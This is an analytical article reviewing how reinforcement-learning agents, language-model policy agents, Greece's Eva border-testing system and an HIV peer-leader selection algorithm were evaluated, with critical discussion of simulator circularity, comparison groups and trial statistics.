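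Compliance may be the bigger problem. In the table, a uniform quota of 15% stops the epidemic but a quota of 20% doesn't, so a city that ordered 15% and got 20% would have more than half its residents infected. The agent's quotas might be as fragile, since Song and colleagues left the problem of errors in the travel and epidemic data to future work. They also assumed that people would want to travel as much during an epidemic as they did in January 2019.

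A follow-up, *Reinforced Contact Tracing and Epidemic Intervention* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2021), tested an agent that restricted individuals instead of areas and kept more than 95% of movement in simulation. But the agent needed each person's movements and health status, and a main aim of the Beijing study had been to avoid that kind of surveillance.

### The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge

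In late 2020 XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions, and the technology company Cognizant offered $500,000 for AI systems that could predict COVID-19 cases and recommend restrictions. According to *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024), 102 teams from 23 countries took part, and the challenge covered 235 countries and regions.

The prediction phase was a prospective test in which teams submitted their programs by 22 December 2020 and the organisers scored them on the cases that followed. In the recommendation phase, the organisers could not score plans on real outcomes because, according to XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020), they had no means of putting the plans into practice. They instead used a "standard predictor", built from the best first-phase entries and a reference model, to estimate how many cases each plan would lead to over the next 30 to 90 days.

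The organisers calculated a plan's cost by adding up the strictness of 12 types of measure, each with a weight. According to the guidelines, for example, closing public transport may cost much more in London than in Los Angeles. *Model-based Prediction and Optimal Control of Pandemics by Non-pharmaceutical Interventions* (2021) describes the weights as a way for strategists to favour some measures over others. In the test, however, the organisers drew the weights at random, and also ran a version with equal weights. This checked whether a system could adapt to a region's preferences, but it did not measure any region's actual economic losses.

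The organisers scored plans without deciding how much strictness a given reduction in cases was worth. Each team could submit up to ten plans per region, and a plan scored a point for every rival plan that it beat on both measures. A plan with 50 daily cases and a strictness of 12 beats one with 60 cases and a strictness of 15. Neither plan beats or loses to one with 30 cases and a strictness of 20.

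Someone still has to choose among the unbeaten plans, which can differ widely. *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020) used the same approach. For Italy on 18 May 2020, its system that minimised cases recommended every measure at maximum strictness, while the one that minimised strictness recommended lifting them all.

A second test measured how useful each entry was as a starting point for evolving new ones. Cognizant's *Phase 2* describes how the organisers copied the entries into neural networks, then evolved these networks by combining and altering them and keeping those with the best trade-offs. Entries scored higher when more of the final networks descended from them.

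Teams had access to the standard predictor before the deadline, so they could tune their plans to the model used to score them. The organisers were aware of this risk, and the judges also considered whether a system was usable, whether its developers could explain it, and whether they had exploited loopholes.

The winners were teams from Valencia in Spain and the Jožef Stefan Institute (JSI) in Slovenia. XPRIZE reports that the Valencia team worked with the regional government to predict a major surge and help officials respond. This was real-world use, but mainly of the forecasts, and without a comparison it can't show that the response improved. XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge* page also states that the systems minimised both infections and economic harm in tests of "what-if" scenarios, but those tests used predicted cases and a strictness score, not economic data.

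### Language models as policymakers

In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), Shi, Guo and colleagues gave each US state its own language-model agent. Every six weeks, each agent received the latest epidemic figures for all the states and exchanged messages with the other agents. It then decided when to admit visitors from each state, but could not change the total number admitted over the six weeks. For example, if Texas expected 60,000 visitors from Arizona, its agent could admit 5,000 in the first week, but had to admit all 60,000 by the end of the sixth. A compartment model, fitted to data from April to December 2020, then calculated the effects of these decisions.

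In a test with Arizona, Mississippi, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia, the agents' policy led to 25.7% fewer infections and 34.0% fewer deaths than the states had really recorded. (The paper's abstract gives 39.0% and 27.0% for states taken together.)

This analysis compares simulated outcomes with recorded ones, so any error in the model's fit is counted as an effect of the policy. The Virginia results suggest that this error may be large. Infections there fell by only about 10%, but deaths fell by 40.8%, and the simulated death rate dropped to nearly zero after August 2020. In the model, changing when visitors arrive can prevent deaths only by preventing or delaying infections, so a state that kept about 90% of its infections would be unlikely to have almost no deaths all autumn. More likely, the model underestimates Virginia's deaths whatever the policy.

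Comparisons between policies in the same simulator are fairer. The agents did better than a travel rule based on expert judgement, and a policy that spread visitors at random did worse than the real record. But the agents' instructions included the actual travel volumes for the next six weeks, which no official had in 2020.

*EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the compartment model with a neural network, called a world model. The network learned from weekly data for the 50 states and Washington DC how hospital admissions, cases and deaths change under 13 types of measure, from information campaigns to stay-at-home orders. A language model proposes measures, and the world model predicts the results. After each batch of simulated epidemics, the system writes lessons for later decisions, such as adjusting the expected effect of a measure in a certain kind of state.

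The team trained the world model on data up to September 2021 and tested the system on eight weeks of the Omicron wave from January 2022. Admissions were 59.3% lower under the full system than under the states' real policies, and 37.5% lower under the best of three rival methods. The world model simulated all these outcomes, including those under the real policies.

The world model seems to overestimate the effect of restrictions. It predicts 406 admissions per 100,000 people under the real policies and 1,544 with no measures, a reduction of 74%. The system's recommendations then reduce predicted admissions by another 59%. Yet Memon and colleagues say that extra strictness made little difference during Omicron. They also found that the world model predicts too many Omicron admissions, and that one of the learned lessons helps by correcting for this. Part of the improvement from 48.0% to 59.3%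 when the system could learn lessons may therefore come from correcting the forecast rather than from better policies.

The abstract also reports that the full system achieved an average reduction of about 16% across six language models on synthetic epidemics. The baseline for this figure, unlike that for the 59%, is the same language model working without the learned lessons or other tools. The reduction ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 29.8% for GPT-4o.

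Without any lessons, recommendations from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B led to fewer simulated admissions than GPT-5's did with lessons. This doesn't necessarily show better reasoning. The score counts admissions but not costs, so a model could do well simply by recommending stricter measures.

### One model in three roles

The headline results look alike, but they rest on different comparisons.

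| System | Compared with | Source of the outcomes | Economic cost | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Beijing | Simple rules | All simulated | Blocked trips | Assumed complete |
| XPRIZE | Other teams' plans | All simulated | Strictness, with mostly random weights | Only as reflected in past data |
| Shi and colleagues, five states | Recorded infections and deaths | Simulated against recorded | Not scored, but total travel fixed | Assumed complete |
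| Memon and colleagues, 59% | States' real policies | All simulated | Not scored, though guidelines limit strictness | Only as reflected in past data |
| Memon and colleagues, 16% | Same language model without lessons or tools | All simulated | Not scored, though guidelines limit strictness | Built into a fixed effect for each level |

In each case, developers used a model to search for a good policy, predict its effects and score it. XPRIZE separated these tasks the most because its standard predictor drew on the work of many teams, but entrants could still optimise against that predictor.

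This circularity both hides the simulator's errors and exaggerates the benefits of the chosen policy, because a search tends to select policies whose benefits the simulator overestimates. Suppose 100 candidate policies would each cut infections by 20% in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best-scoring policy will appear to cut infections by about 45%, though its true effect is 20%. With 10,000 candidates, the apparent cut rises to nearly 60%. A more thorough search therefore exaggerates the benefit more, even without any misconduct.

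### Scoring the policy elsewhere

One remedy is to score the chosen policy in a second simulator. If the two simulators' errors are unrelated, the policy in the example will score 20% on average, the correct figure. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, about what Dudley and Eisenberg found among COVID-19 forecasting models, it will average 35%.

Memon and colleagues reran six methods' policies for their synthetic COVID-19 epidemics in the compartment model that had generated the data. The full system's reduction in admissions rose from 22.0% to 25.5%, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. This is good evidence that the system was not exploiting quirks of the world model. But the world model had learned to imitate that compartment model, so the two share its assumptions, including that a full lockdown always cuts transmission by 70%, however long restrictions have already lasted.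 The team could not repeat the check for the 59.3% result, because the real epidemic did not come from a known simulator.

The second simulator also allowed a comparison with a fixed rule that made measures stricter as the epidemic got worse. A health department could adopt such a rule without any AI, so this comparison is more informative than one with the states' past decisions. The rule cut admissions by 21.4%, while the language model without lessons cut them by 36.5% at about the same average strictness. The language model's advantage therefore came from when and where it applied the measures.

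The system did worse when the epidemic changed. When the researchers applied lessons from Omicron to simulated first waves, admissions rose by 12.1%. A health department facing a new virus would similarly have lessons only from earlier epidemics.

*Synthetic epidemics with known effects* test whether a model can estimate what a policy does. The researchers behind *SL-BiLEM* simulated individual people to create epidemics with and without a policy, so they knew its true effect τ. They then fitted their own model, a compartment model that also represents how people respond to risk, and compared its estimate τ̂ with the truth:

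$$\text{treatment-effect accuracy} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{\tau} - \tau|}{|\tau|}\right).$$

If a policy really prevents 1,000 cases and the model's estimate is 850 or 1,150, the accuracy is 0.85. The model scored at least 0.85 in all 27 experiments, and its 95% intervals always contained the true effect. These results are stronger evidence than a good fit to case counts, because the simulator that generated the data had a different structure from the model being tested. However, a model that fails about one time in ten could still have passed all 27 experiments, and the same researchers designed both the test and the model.

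The estimates also depended heavily on the basic transmission rate. Changing it by 20% shifted a policy's estimated effect by up to 113.8%, and an estimate that far from the truth would score zero. The ranking of the policies stayed the same in 95% of these runs, which is encouraging because a recommender mainly needs to rank policies correctly. But the runs changed only the parameter values in one model and kept its structure fixed. In the reopening example, models A and B fit the same case curve, yet A would favour halving infections at home over closing restaurants and B would favour the reverse.

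A better version of this test would keep the simulators secret. An independent organiser could write several, with different assumptions about fatigue, compliance and where people get infected, and run each team's policies in all of them after the submission deadline. XPRIZE already had most of what such a contest would need.

Studies can use real data by replaying a past policy change, as the French study of the autumn 2020 lockdown did. Memon and colleagues replayed Ohio's Delta wave. When their world model simulated the state's actual measures, its average error was 1.56 per 100,000 people. The agent's alternative lowered the simulated peak hospital burden by 1.68 per 100,000. That is only slightly more than the error, although some of the error would cancel out between two runs of the same model.

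Replaying a past outbreak can't show whether the agent's alternative would have worked, because nobody tried it. The language model may also have already learned what happened from its training data, since Shi and colleagues' instructions named the states. For Ohio, EpiWorld proposed masking, testing and tracing instead of broad closures. Memon and colleagues note that this agrees with later studies of the Delta wave, but the model may have learned it from those studies.

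### The case for starting in a simulator

Reinforcement learning needs failures to learn from, and in a real epidemic those failures would cause deaths. No city could let an untrained agent lift every restriction to see what happened. The competing methods that Memon and colleagues trained each took 200,000 simulated steps, which at one step a week is more than 3,800 years of epidemics, many of them badly managed.

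Expert panels, the usual alternative to simulation, are also poorly tested. *Optimizing non-pharmaceutical intervention strategies against COVID-19 using artificial intelligence* notes that they typically drew up the plans during the pandemic, with no assurance that the plans would work in the time expected. A simulator at least makes the assumptions explicit.

A failure in a simulator is also more informative than a success. If hospitals overflow under a policy in a model that the policy's own developers built and tuned, a city has good reason to reject it. A policy that passes has only met a minimum standard. Austin's simulated comparison was most useful in ruling out the trigger based on France's system.

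The danger of trying restrictions on real people only partly justifies testing agents solely in simulators. A health department could record an agent's recommendation each week alongside what officials decided, without following it. This would put nobody at risk and would show how often the agent proposed something illegal, unworkable or very different from its advice the week before, though not whether its advice would have saved lives. Where a bad choice does little harm, as in Greece's choice of which travellers to test, a system can learn from real results.

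## Greece's system for choosing which travellers to test

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 with enough laboratory capacity to test about one arriving traveller in six. From 6 August to 30 October, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test. Like the agents that recommend restrictions in simulators, Eva used reinforcement learning, but it learned from real test results. It worked at 40 airports, seaports and land border crossings, so its results are not direct evidence about allocating tests within a city.

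Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who built Eva with the Greek government, describe its design in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. In August and September, Eva allocated about 5,400 tests a day. Greece used only laboratory PCR tests, and new equipment would have taken three to six months to arrive, so the number of tests was fixed for the summer. The government had originally planned to test arrivals at random.

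### Estimating risk from very few cases

Each household had to fill in a form before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, its members' age groups and genders, and its destination in Greece. These details allow more than 500,000 combinations, too many to estimate separately. Eva began by treating each country as one *type* of traveller, then split off a group only where its test results differed clearly from the rest of its country. Madrid, for example, could become a separate type from the rest of Spain. Over the summer, this procedure split off a handful of regions and never used age or gender.

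Even with so few types, infection rates were hard to estimate because only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected. If Greece tested 50 people from a small country and one was positive, the raw estimate would be 2%, ten times the typical rate. If none was positive, it would be zero. In data from late August, the team found that these raw percentages were less accurate than assuming that nobody from any country was infected.

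Eva therefore pulled each type's estimate towards the average for all types:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{S}{S+n}\,\bar{r} + \frac{n}{S+n}\cdot\frac{x}{n}.$$

Here n is the number of travellers of that type tested in the past two weeks, x is the number who tested positive, and r̄ is the average positive rate across types. S is the weight given to that average, measured in tests, and the team estimated it from the data. If S is 300 and the average is 0.2%, one positive in 50 tests gives an estimate of 0.46% instead of the raw 2%. Sixty positives in 3,000 tests have the same raw rate but give an estimate of 1.84%, because the sample is much larger than S.

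The team tested but did not adopt gradient-boosted trees, the method behind the metropolitan flu forecasts. Adding a single invented positive case from one country changed the trees' estimates for other countries by between -81% and +504%. Greek officials could hardly have defended such swings, since they also used the system's estimates to place mobile testing units and set entry rules for particular countries.

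### Testing the unknown as well as the risky

A system that always tested the riskiest types of traveller would soon have no recent data on the others, and could miss a sudden outbreak among them. Greece's system therefore has to test groups that existing data suggest are risky (*exploit*) and also groups with little data (*explore*). Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. *Empowering Epidemic Response* explains that each type of traveller is one machine, or "arm".

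Eva gave each traveller type an index that combined its estimated prevalence with the value of learning more about it. It assigned a test to the type with the highest index, updated the index, and repeated until the tests ran out. It counted the value of learning only for the next day, because the epidemic changed so fast that results soon became useless.

Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, but Eva had to allocate each day's tests in the morning. A standard algorithm would keep sending tests to an uncertain group for two days, because no results had come back to reduce the uncertainty. Eva instead treated every pending test as if it had already returned the expected result, which left the estimated prevalence unchanged but reduced the uncertainty.

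Bastani and colleagues show how much this adjustment mattered with data for 1 September, when one country had an estimated 2.89 infections per 1,000 travellers and another had 0.54. Without the adjustment, the algorithm would have tested about 30% of travellers from the first country and more than half of those from the second. With it, the algorithm would have tested nearly everyone from the first and very few from the second.

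Some of the team's collaborators initially thought the exploratory tests were a waste. The team displayed the estimates with their confidence intervals on officials' dashboards, so that officials could see which apparently safe countries might be unsafe.

### Estimating what other policies would have found

Nobody ran random testing alongside Eva, so the number of infections random testing would have found can only be estimated. The team's 2021 companion paper in *Nature* did this by reweighting Eva's own results.

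Suppose 1,000 travellers of type A and 1,000 of type B arrive. The border tests 100 of type A and finds 5 infections, and tests 400 of type B and finds 4. Each positive in type A stands for 10 travellers, because the border tested one in ten, so type A probably had 50 infections. Each positive in type B stands for 2.5 travellers, which implies 10 infections. To estimate what another policy would have found, multiply each type's positives by the ratio of the new number of tests to the old one:

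$$\text{infections found} = \sum_k x_k\,\frac{T'_k}{T_k},$$

where x is the number of positives of type k, T is the number of tests actually used on that type, and T′ is the number under the other policy. With 250 tests for each type, this gives 5 × 2.5 + 4 × 0.625 = 15.

| Tests for A / B | Basis | Expected infections found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 400 | What the border did | 9 |
| 250 / 250 | Equal testing | 15 |
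| 417 / 83 | In proportion to prevalence | 21.7 |
| 500 / 0 | Riskiest type only | 25 |

Every row uses 500 tests. In this example, the actual allocation at the border was worse than equal testing because most tests went to the safer group.

The calculation assumes that the tested travellers of each type resembled the untested ones. That is plausible if Eva chose randomly within each type, but its choices also depended on where people landed, because each port had its own supply of tests. If visitors to a nightlife island were more often infected than people from the same country landing in Athens, and the island had fewer tests, weighting by country alone would make the estimate too low. Weighting by both country and port would fix this.

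The comparison between policies also assumes that the same people would have travelled under either one. Missed infections matter less, because they do not change the comparison if the tests miss the same share in every type of traveller.

Reweighting can't work for a group that nobody tested. If the border had used all 500 tests on type A, the data would be consistent with no infections in type B or with hundreds. Testing very few travellers is almost as bad. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 type B travellers were infected and the border tested only 10 travellers of that type. About nine times out of ten it would find no infections and estimate zero, and otherwise it would usually find one and estimate 100. The estimates would be right on average, but almost any single one would be badly wrong. Eva's exploratory tests helped it find new outbreaks, and they also gave researchers the data to evaluate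 it.

### What Eva found

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Greece would have needed 85% more tests to find as many at random. In October, Eva found 1.36 times as many. *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece*, published by Exemplars in Global Health, reports that Eva found two to four times as many during peak travel. This range presumably describes the busiest days, since the 1.85 figure covers the two peak months.

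The advantage may have been smaller in October because fewer people were travelling. When there are enough tests for most arrivals, it matters less who gets them, and if everyone gets a test, all policies find the same infections.

Even in the peak months, Eva probably missed most infected travellers. Randomly testing 17% of arrivals would find about 17% of the infected ones, so Eva, which found 1.85 times as many, would have found about 31%. The number of infections found each day was also small. If 2 in every 1,000 travellers were infected, 5,400 random tests a day would find about 11 infections, and Eva would find about 20. This rough estimate fits the 2 to 5 positives per 1,000 tests at Greek borders that Bogogiannidou, Koureas and colleagues (2023) report in *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*.

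A simple rule based on published statistics would also beat random testing, so comparing Eva with random testing doesn't show whether it needed to learn from its own results. The team therefore compared it with three policies that tested travellers in proportion to their country's cases per head, deaths per head or share of positive tests. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these policies in the peak months, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October.

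Bastani and colleagues attribute this gain "solely" to learning from recent test results. That is too strong, because testing in proportion to risk is inefficient even when the true prevalence is known. In the table, it finds 21.7 infections in that case, compared with 25 from testing only the riskiest type. A fairer comparison would have been with a policy that used the published figures to rank countries and tested travellers from the highest-ranked ones first.

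According to Knowledge at Wharton, the team also estimated that Eva detected a spike in a country's infections a median of nine days earlier than machine-learning models using only public data. Eva's data came from people travelling to Greece, whereas official figures come from people who get tested in their own countries, often because they are ill.

### Infections found and infections averted

Exemplars in Global Health claims in a headline that Eva slowed the spread of COVID-19, but its figures count infections found. The number of infections averted depends on what would have happened if those infections had gone undetected.

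Suppose that isolating an infected traveller stops them from infecting 0.5 people on average. Over five rounds of transmission, isolation prevents about 3 infections in total if each of those people would have infected 1.1 others, and about 1.7 if each would have infected 0.8. The benefit is smaller if the traveller infects people while waiting for the result or ignores the advice to isolate. Some of the people protected in August would have caught the virus in the autumn wave anyway. Eva's test data don't include information on onward transmission, compliance with isolation or later infections.

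Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece*, compared the genomes of 389 virus samples from Greece with samples from around the world to identify infections that came from abroad. The imported share was 41% in March, 11.5% from April to June, under travel restrictions, and 8.8% from July to September, after Greece had reopened. They concluded that border screening and other public health measures had prevented imported cases from spreading.

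However, if deaths are a fair guide to the number of infections, imported infections roughly doubled after the reopening, even though their share fell. Greece had 91 COVID-19 deaths linked to April–June and 244 linked to July–September. The summer samples were few (132 of 15,869 diagnosed cases) and came mostly from the Athens area instead of the tourist islands. Masks, distancing and local lockdowns were in use at the same time, and four of the paper's authors had also worked on Eva. The study is good evidence that tourists were not driving Athens's epidemic, but it can't show how much of that was due to Eva.

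The study by Bogogiannidou and colleagues, one of whom also worked on Eva, did cover a tourist island, Crete. They tested leftover blood samples for antibodies. In September 2020, after the busiest months, the infection rates were nearly the same in Crete (1.22%) and on the mainland (1.12%). They diverged in November, when tourism had almost stopped and the mainland had a large second wave. By December, 2.58% of people in Crete had been infected, compared with 10.75% on the mainland, although Crete had received about two million travellers.

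Eva also operated in both places, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect even if the gap had opened in August. Bogogiannidou and colleagues suggest other explanations, including outdoor activities, sunshine and limited contact between tourists and residents. They also note that other studies have found that travel has long-term effects on an epidemic.

A direct test of Eva's effect on infections among residents would have needed a comparison group. For example, Greece could have randomly assigned some islands to Eva and others to random testing, then compared later infections.

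### From borders to city districts

A city can treat its districts as Eva treated countries, pulling noisy estimates for small districts towards the city average and reserving some tests for districts it knows little about. Two American projects have tried similar methods.

*Evaluation of Allocation Schemes of COVID-19 Testing Resources* (Chugg, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in East San Jose, California, where community health workers offered tests door to door in the winter of 2020–21. One method, *uncertainty sampling*, ranked areas by the top of the 95% confidence interval for their positivity, the share of tests that are positive. An area with 1 positive in 10 tests has an upper limit of about 45%, while one with 15 in 100 has a limit of about 24%, so the first area gets priority although its measured positivity is lower. The trial compared this method with visiting areas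 that had many recent cases and with letting the health workers choose.

| Method | Tests | Positive | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 195 | 10.8% | 23.4% |
| Areas with many recent cases | 153 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Health workers' local knowledge | 361 | 6.4% | 50.5% |

Uncertainty sampling had the highest positivity, but positivity is the right measure only when tests are the scarce resource, as they were at the Greek border. In a door-to-door programme, workers' time may be scarcer. Multiplying positivity by the response rate gives roughly 2.5 infections found per 100 visits for uncertainty sampling and 3.2 for local knowledge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

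The project in Columbus, Ohio, provides much weaker evidence. Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, used an algorithm called *Thompson sampling* to choose library branches for pop-up testing. For each site, the algorithm draws a random value from the range of plausible positivity rates, then picks the site with the highest value. It usually picks sites with high estimated rates, but sometimes picks sites whose rates are uncertain. The algorithm chose the sites for only the last four of 16 events. In the final two weeks, 5.7% of tests were positive, about the same as the 5.4% over the whole study. The researchers presented the project as a feasibility study and said that measuring effectiveness would take a large cluster-randomised trial.

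Eva's evaluation method is harder to transfer to cities than its algorithm. Greece could select travellers from a list of expected arrivals, so those tested could represent the untested ones of their type. City residents decide whether to visit a testing site or open the door to a tester, and people with symptoms are more likely to do so. If 5 of 100 volunteers in a district test positive, the district's infection rate may not be 5%, and reweighting the results would carry that error into every comparison.

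A city could avoid much of this problem by choosing sites partly at random and comparing whole districts. The East San Jose team did this on a small scale. It listed twice as many high-priority areas as its workers could visit, then randomly chose half of them. Under uncertainty sampling, total testing, including tests at other sites, was 90% higher in the visited areas than in the others, so the visits added tests instead of replacing ones that people would have got elsewhere. Chugg and colleagues could not measure the effect on infections, though, because extra testing changes who gets counted as a case. To measure that, a city would need an outcome that doesn't depend on how many people its programme tests, such as hospital admissions or the amount of virus in sewage.

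## Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention in Los Angeles

Researchers in Los Angeles compared their algorithm for choosing peer leaders with the usual method and with no programme, using a separate group of people for each. Greece's Eva system had no comparison group. Between September 2016 and October 2018, the Los Angeles researchers recruited 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres, which offer food, clothing and case management to young people experiencing homelessness.

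Estimates of HIV prevalence among homeless young people in the United States range from 3% to 11.5%, according to *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention* (Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020), an early report of the Los Angeles trial. The trial trained *peer leaders* to talk to their friends about condoms and HIV testing. Peer-leader programmes have worked in many settings, but some have failed, possibly because the organisers trained the wrong people. The standard advice is to train the most popular people. Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021), in *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV*, tested whether an algorithm could recommend better peer leaders.

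### How the algorithm chooses

Computer scientists call this problem *influence maximisation*. Given a network of friends and a limited number of people to inform at the start, the task is to choose the starting group from which a message will reach the most others. *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2018) describes the team's algorithm, CHANGE, which works in three steps.

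1. *Sample the network.* Asking everyone at a centre about their friends takes a research team days. CHANGE instead picks a young person at random to interview, then picks one of the friends that person names. It repeats this until about a fifth of the group has been interviewed. The friends are useful because popular people appear on more lists. In a pilot with 64 young people, the average participant had 2.98 friends, while a randomly chosen friend had 4.04.
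2. *Model how the message spreads.* The model assumes that each person who hears the message passes it to each friend with probability p. Nobody knows p, so CHANGE tries ten values between 0 and 1 and looks for one that works reasonably well whatever the truth is.
3. *Add leaders one at a time.* Each new leader is the person who would add the most to the expected reach of those already chosen. Someone whose friends have mostly heard the message already adds little.

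For step 2, let g(pᵢ, pⱼ) be the expected number of people reached when the algorithm plans for pᵢ but the true value is pⱼ. CHANGE plans with

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p_i}\ \min_{p_j}\ \frac{g(p_i, p_j)}{g(p_j, p_j)},$$

which is the value whose worst result, as a share of what the algorithm could have achieved by knowing the truth, is best. In two networks of about 150 homeless young people, this value was 0.2, and the worst results were 89% and 93%.

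Step 3 also allows for people who don't turn up. The team trained leaders in groups of up to five over three weeks, and CHANGE assumed that each person invited had a 50% chance of attending. After each session, it used the attendance list to plan the next invitations.

In simulations on three real networks, CHANGE reached 70–88% as many people as a version given the whole network. The model covers only who hears the message, not whether they change their behavior.

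### Why the most popular people can be a poor choice

Suppose a centre can train two leaders. Ana and Ben are friends with each other and share the same four other friends, so each has five. Cleo has only two friends, who know nobody in Ana and Ben's group. Choosing the two most popular people would mean training Ana and Ben. The table shows the average number of people who would know the message, counting the two leaders and anyone they tell directly.

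| Leaders | If p is 0.05 | If p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 2.39 | 5.0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 2.35 | 5.5 |

When leaders usually succeed in passing on the message, Cleo is the better second choice, because most of the people Ben tells have already heard it from Ana. When leaders rarely succeed, Ben is the better choice, because a second attempt to reach the four friends he shares with Ana is worth slightly more than a first attempt to reach Cleo's two. Wilder and colleagues found the same pattern in a real network, where CHANGE chose leaders close together in the centre when p was low and spread them out when p was high.

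This overlap is common because popular people tend to be friends with one another. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, point out that choosing leaders by popularity would typically produce a connected cluster in the middle of the network.

### Three groups at three centres

At each centre, the researchers ran all three arms of the trial, one at a time, with at least six months between them so that new people could replace earlier clients. This made nine separate networks. In the algorithm arm (253 people), CHANGE chose about 20% of the participants as leaders. In the popularity arm (209 people), the team chose the 20% with the most friends at the centre. The third arm (251 people) got only the centres' usual services, which included free condoms and weekly HIV testing on site.

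Leaders in both programmes got the same four-hour training and seven weeks of half-hour check-ins. They received $60 for the training and $20 for each check-in. The most common number of check-ins attended was four.

The researchers surveyed 472 participants again after one month and 415 after three. Dropout was highest in the popularity arm, where 59% answered the questions about sex at one month, compared with 68% in the algorithm arm and 70% in the arm with no programme. People who used the centres less often were also more likely to drop out.

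The arms also differed at the start. For example, 26% of the popularity arm were sleeping on the street or in similar places, compared with 40% of the algorithm arm. The analysis adjusted for housing, age, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, race, relationship status and centre. It also included a separate term for the leaders, so the estimates for each arm mainly describe changes among people who had no training.

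### Condom use and HIV testing

The odds ratios in the table compare the trend in each programme with the trend in the arm with no programme. A ratio below 1 means the behaviour fell more, or rose less, than it did without a programme. This is a good result for sex without a condom but a bad one for HIV testing.

| Outcome | Arm | Start | 1 month | 3 months | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
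| Anal sex without a condom, past month | Algorithm | 27% | 18% | 18% | 0.67 (0.46–0.95) |
| | Popularity | 33% | 35% | 24% | 0.78 (0.52–1.15) |
| | No programme | 22% | 21% | 24% | |
| Vaginal sex without a condom, past month | Algorithm | 36% | 30% | 20% | 0.75 (0.55–1.03) |
| | Popularity | 42% | 43% | 32% | 0.85 (0.60–1.22) |
| | No programme | 46% | 35% | 40% | |
| HIV test, past six months | Algorithm | 74% | 82% | 75% | 0.73 (0.52–1.03) |
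| | Popularity | 67% | 80% | 74% | 0.91 (0.58–1.41) |
| | No programme | 72% | 81% | 83% | |

The only clear improvement was a drop in anal sex without a condom in the algorithm arm. The p-value for this result is below 0.001 in the article's abstract but 0.03 in its table. The team tested four outcomes in each of two arms. If neither programme had any effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time.

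Neither programme increased HIV testing, although leaders were supposed to promote it. If anything, testing grew more slowly in the algorithm arm than with no programme. The leaders became more likely to get tested (odds ratio 1.82, interval 1.07–3.09), but the people around them did not.

An earlier pilot had looked much better. *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders* (Rice, Petering and colleagues, 2016) followed 62 young people, and the share with a recent HIV test rose from 57.9% to 82.4% in a month. But the pilot had no comparison group, and in the full trial, testing rose by 9 percentage points in a month even among people who had no peer leaders. The researchers suggest that answering a survey about testing may encourage people to get tested where testing is easily available.

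Scores on a six-question HIV quiz improved by the same amount in both programmes relative to no programme. Most of that gain came from the peer leaders, and once the analysis separated them out, neither programme's improvement was statistically significant.

### Was it the algorithm or the peer leaders?

Comparing the algorithm arm with no programme measures the combined effect of having peer leaders and how the team chose them. Only the comparison with the popularity arm isolates the effect of the choice. Rice and colleagues conclude that the algorithm was the better way to choose peer leaders, partly because the reduction in condomless anal sex was statistically significant in the algorithm arm but not in the popularity arm. That difference in significance doesn't support their conclusion, because the two estimates, 0.67 and 0.78, are close and their intervals overlap almost completely.

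The researchers also compared the two arms, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. By the one-month survey, anal sex without a condom had fallen more in the algorithm arm (odds ratio 0.43, interval 0.19–0.97), but by three months the rate had fallen by about 9 percentage points in both arms. At most, then, the algorithm produced the same improvement sooner, which could still matter because many of these young people leave a centre within months.

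Even the difference in speed is uncertain, because the first 54 people in the popularity arm, about a quarter of it, were asked a different question about condoms. Most participants reported whether they had used one the last time they had sex with each recent partner. The 54 reported how often they had used one over the month, and the team counted anything short of "almost always" as sex without a condom. That probably raised the popularity arm's rates of sex without a condom, and it makes changes in those rates harder to interpret.

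The strongest evidence against a special benefit from the algorithm comes from a later analysis of the same trial. CHANGE is supposed to work by spreading conversations further through the network. DiGuiseppi, Davis and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a Three-Group Social Network Intervention on Sexual Health Conversations*, found that the number of people participants talked to about sexual health rose in both programmes. The difference between them was not significant, and the estimated increase was larger in the popularity arm (0.40 against 0.22). These conversations helped explain the gains in HIV knowledge, but not the change in condom use. If the algorithm did improve condom use, it must have done so in a way that the survey of conversations missed.

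The popularity arm also differed somewhat from ordinary practice, because counting everyone's friends requires interviewing the whole group, which few centres have the resources to do. *The key design features and effectiveness of social network interventions*, a review of HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries, found that organisers chose people at random, took referrals from local organisations or advertised on social media. The Los Angeles trial had no arm with leaders chosen at random or by staff, so it can't show whether CHANGE would work better than what a centre would otherwise do.

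### Nine networks and self-reported behaviour

The researchers could not randomise individuals, because people in the same network talk to each other and the programme would have reached everyone. They call the trial quasi-experimental. With only three networks per arm, a local change, such as a new clinic near one centre, could easily be mistaken for an effect of the programme.

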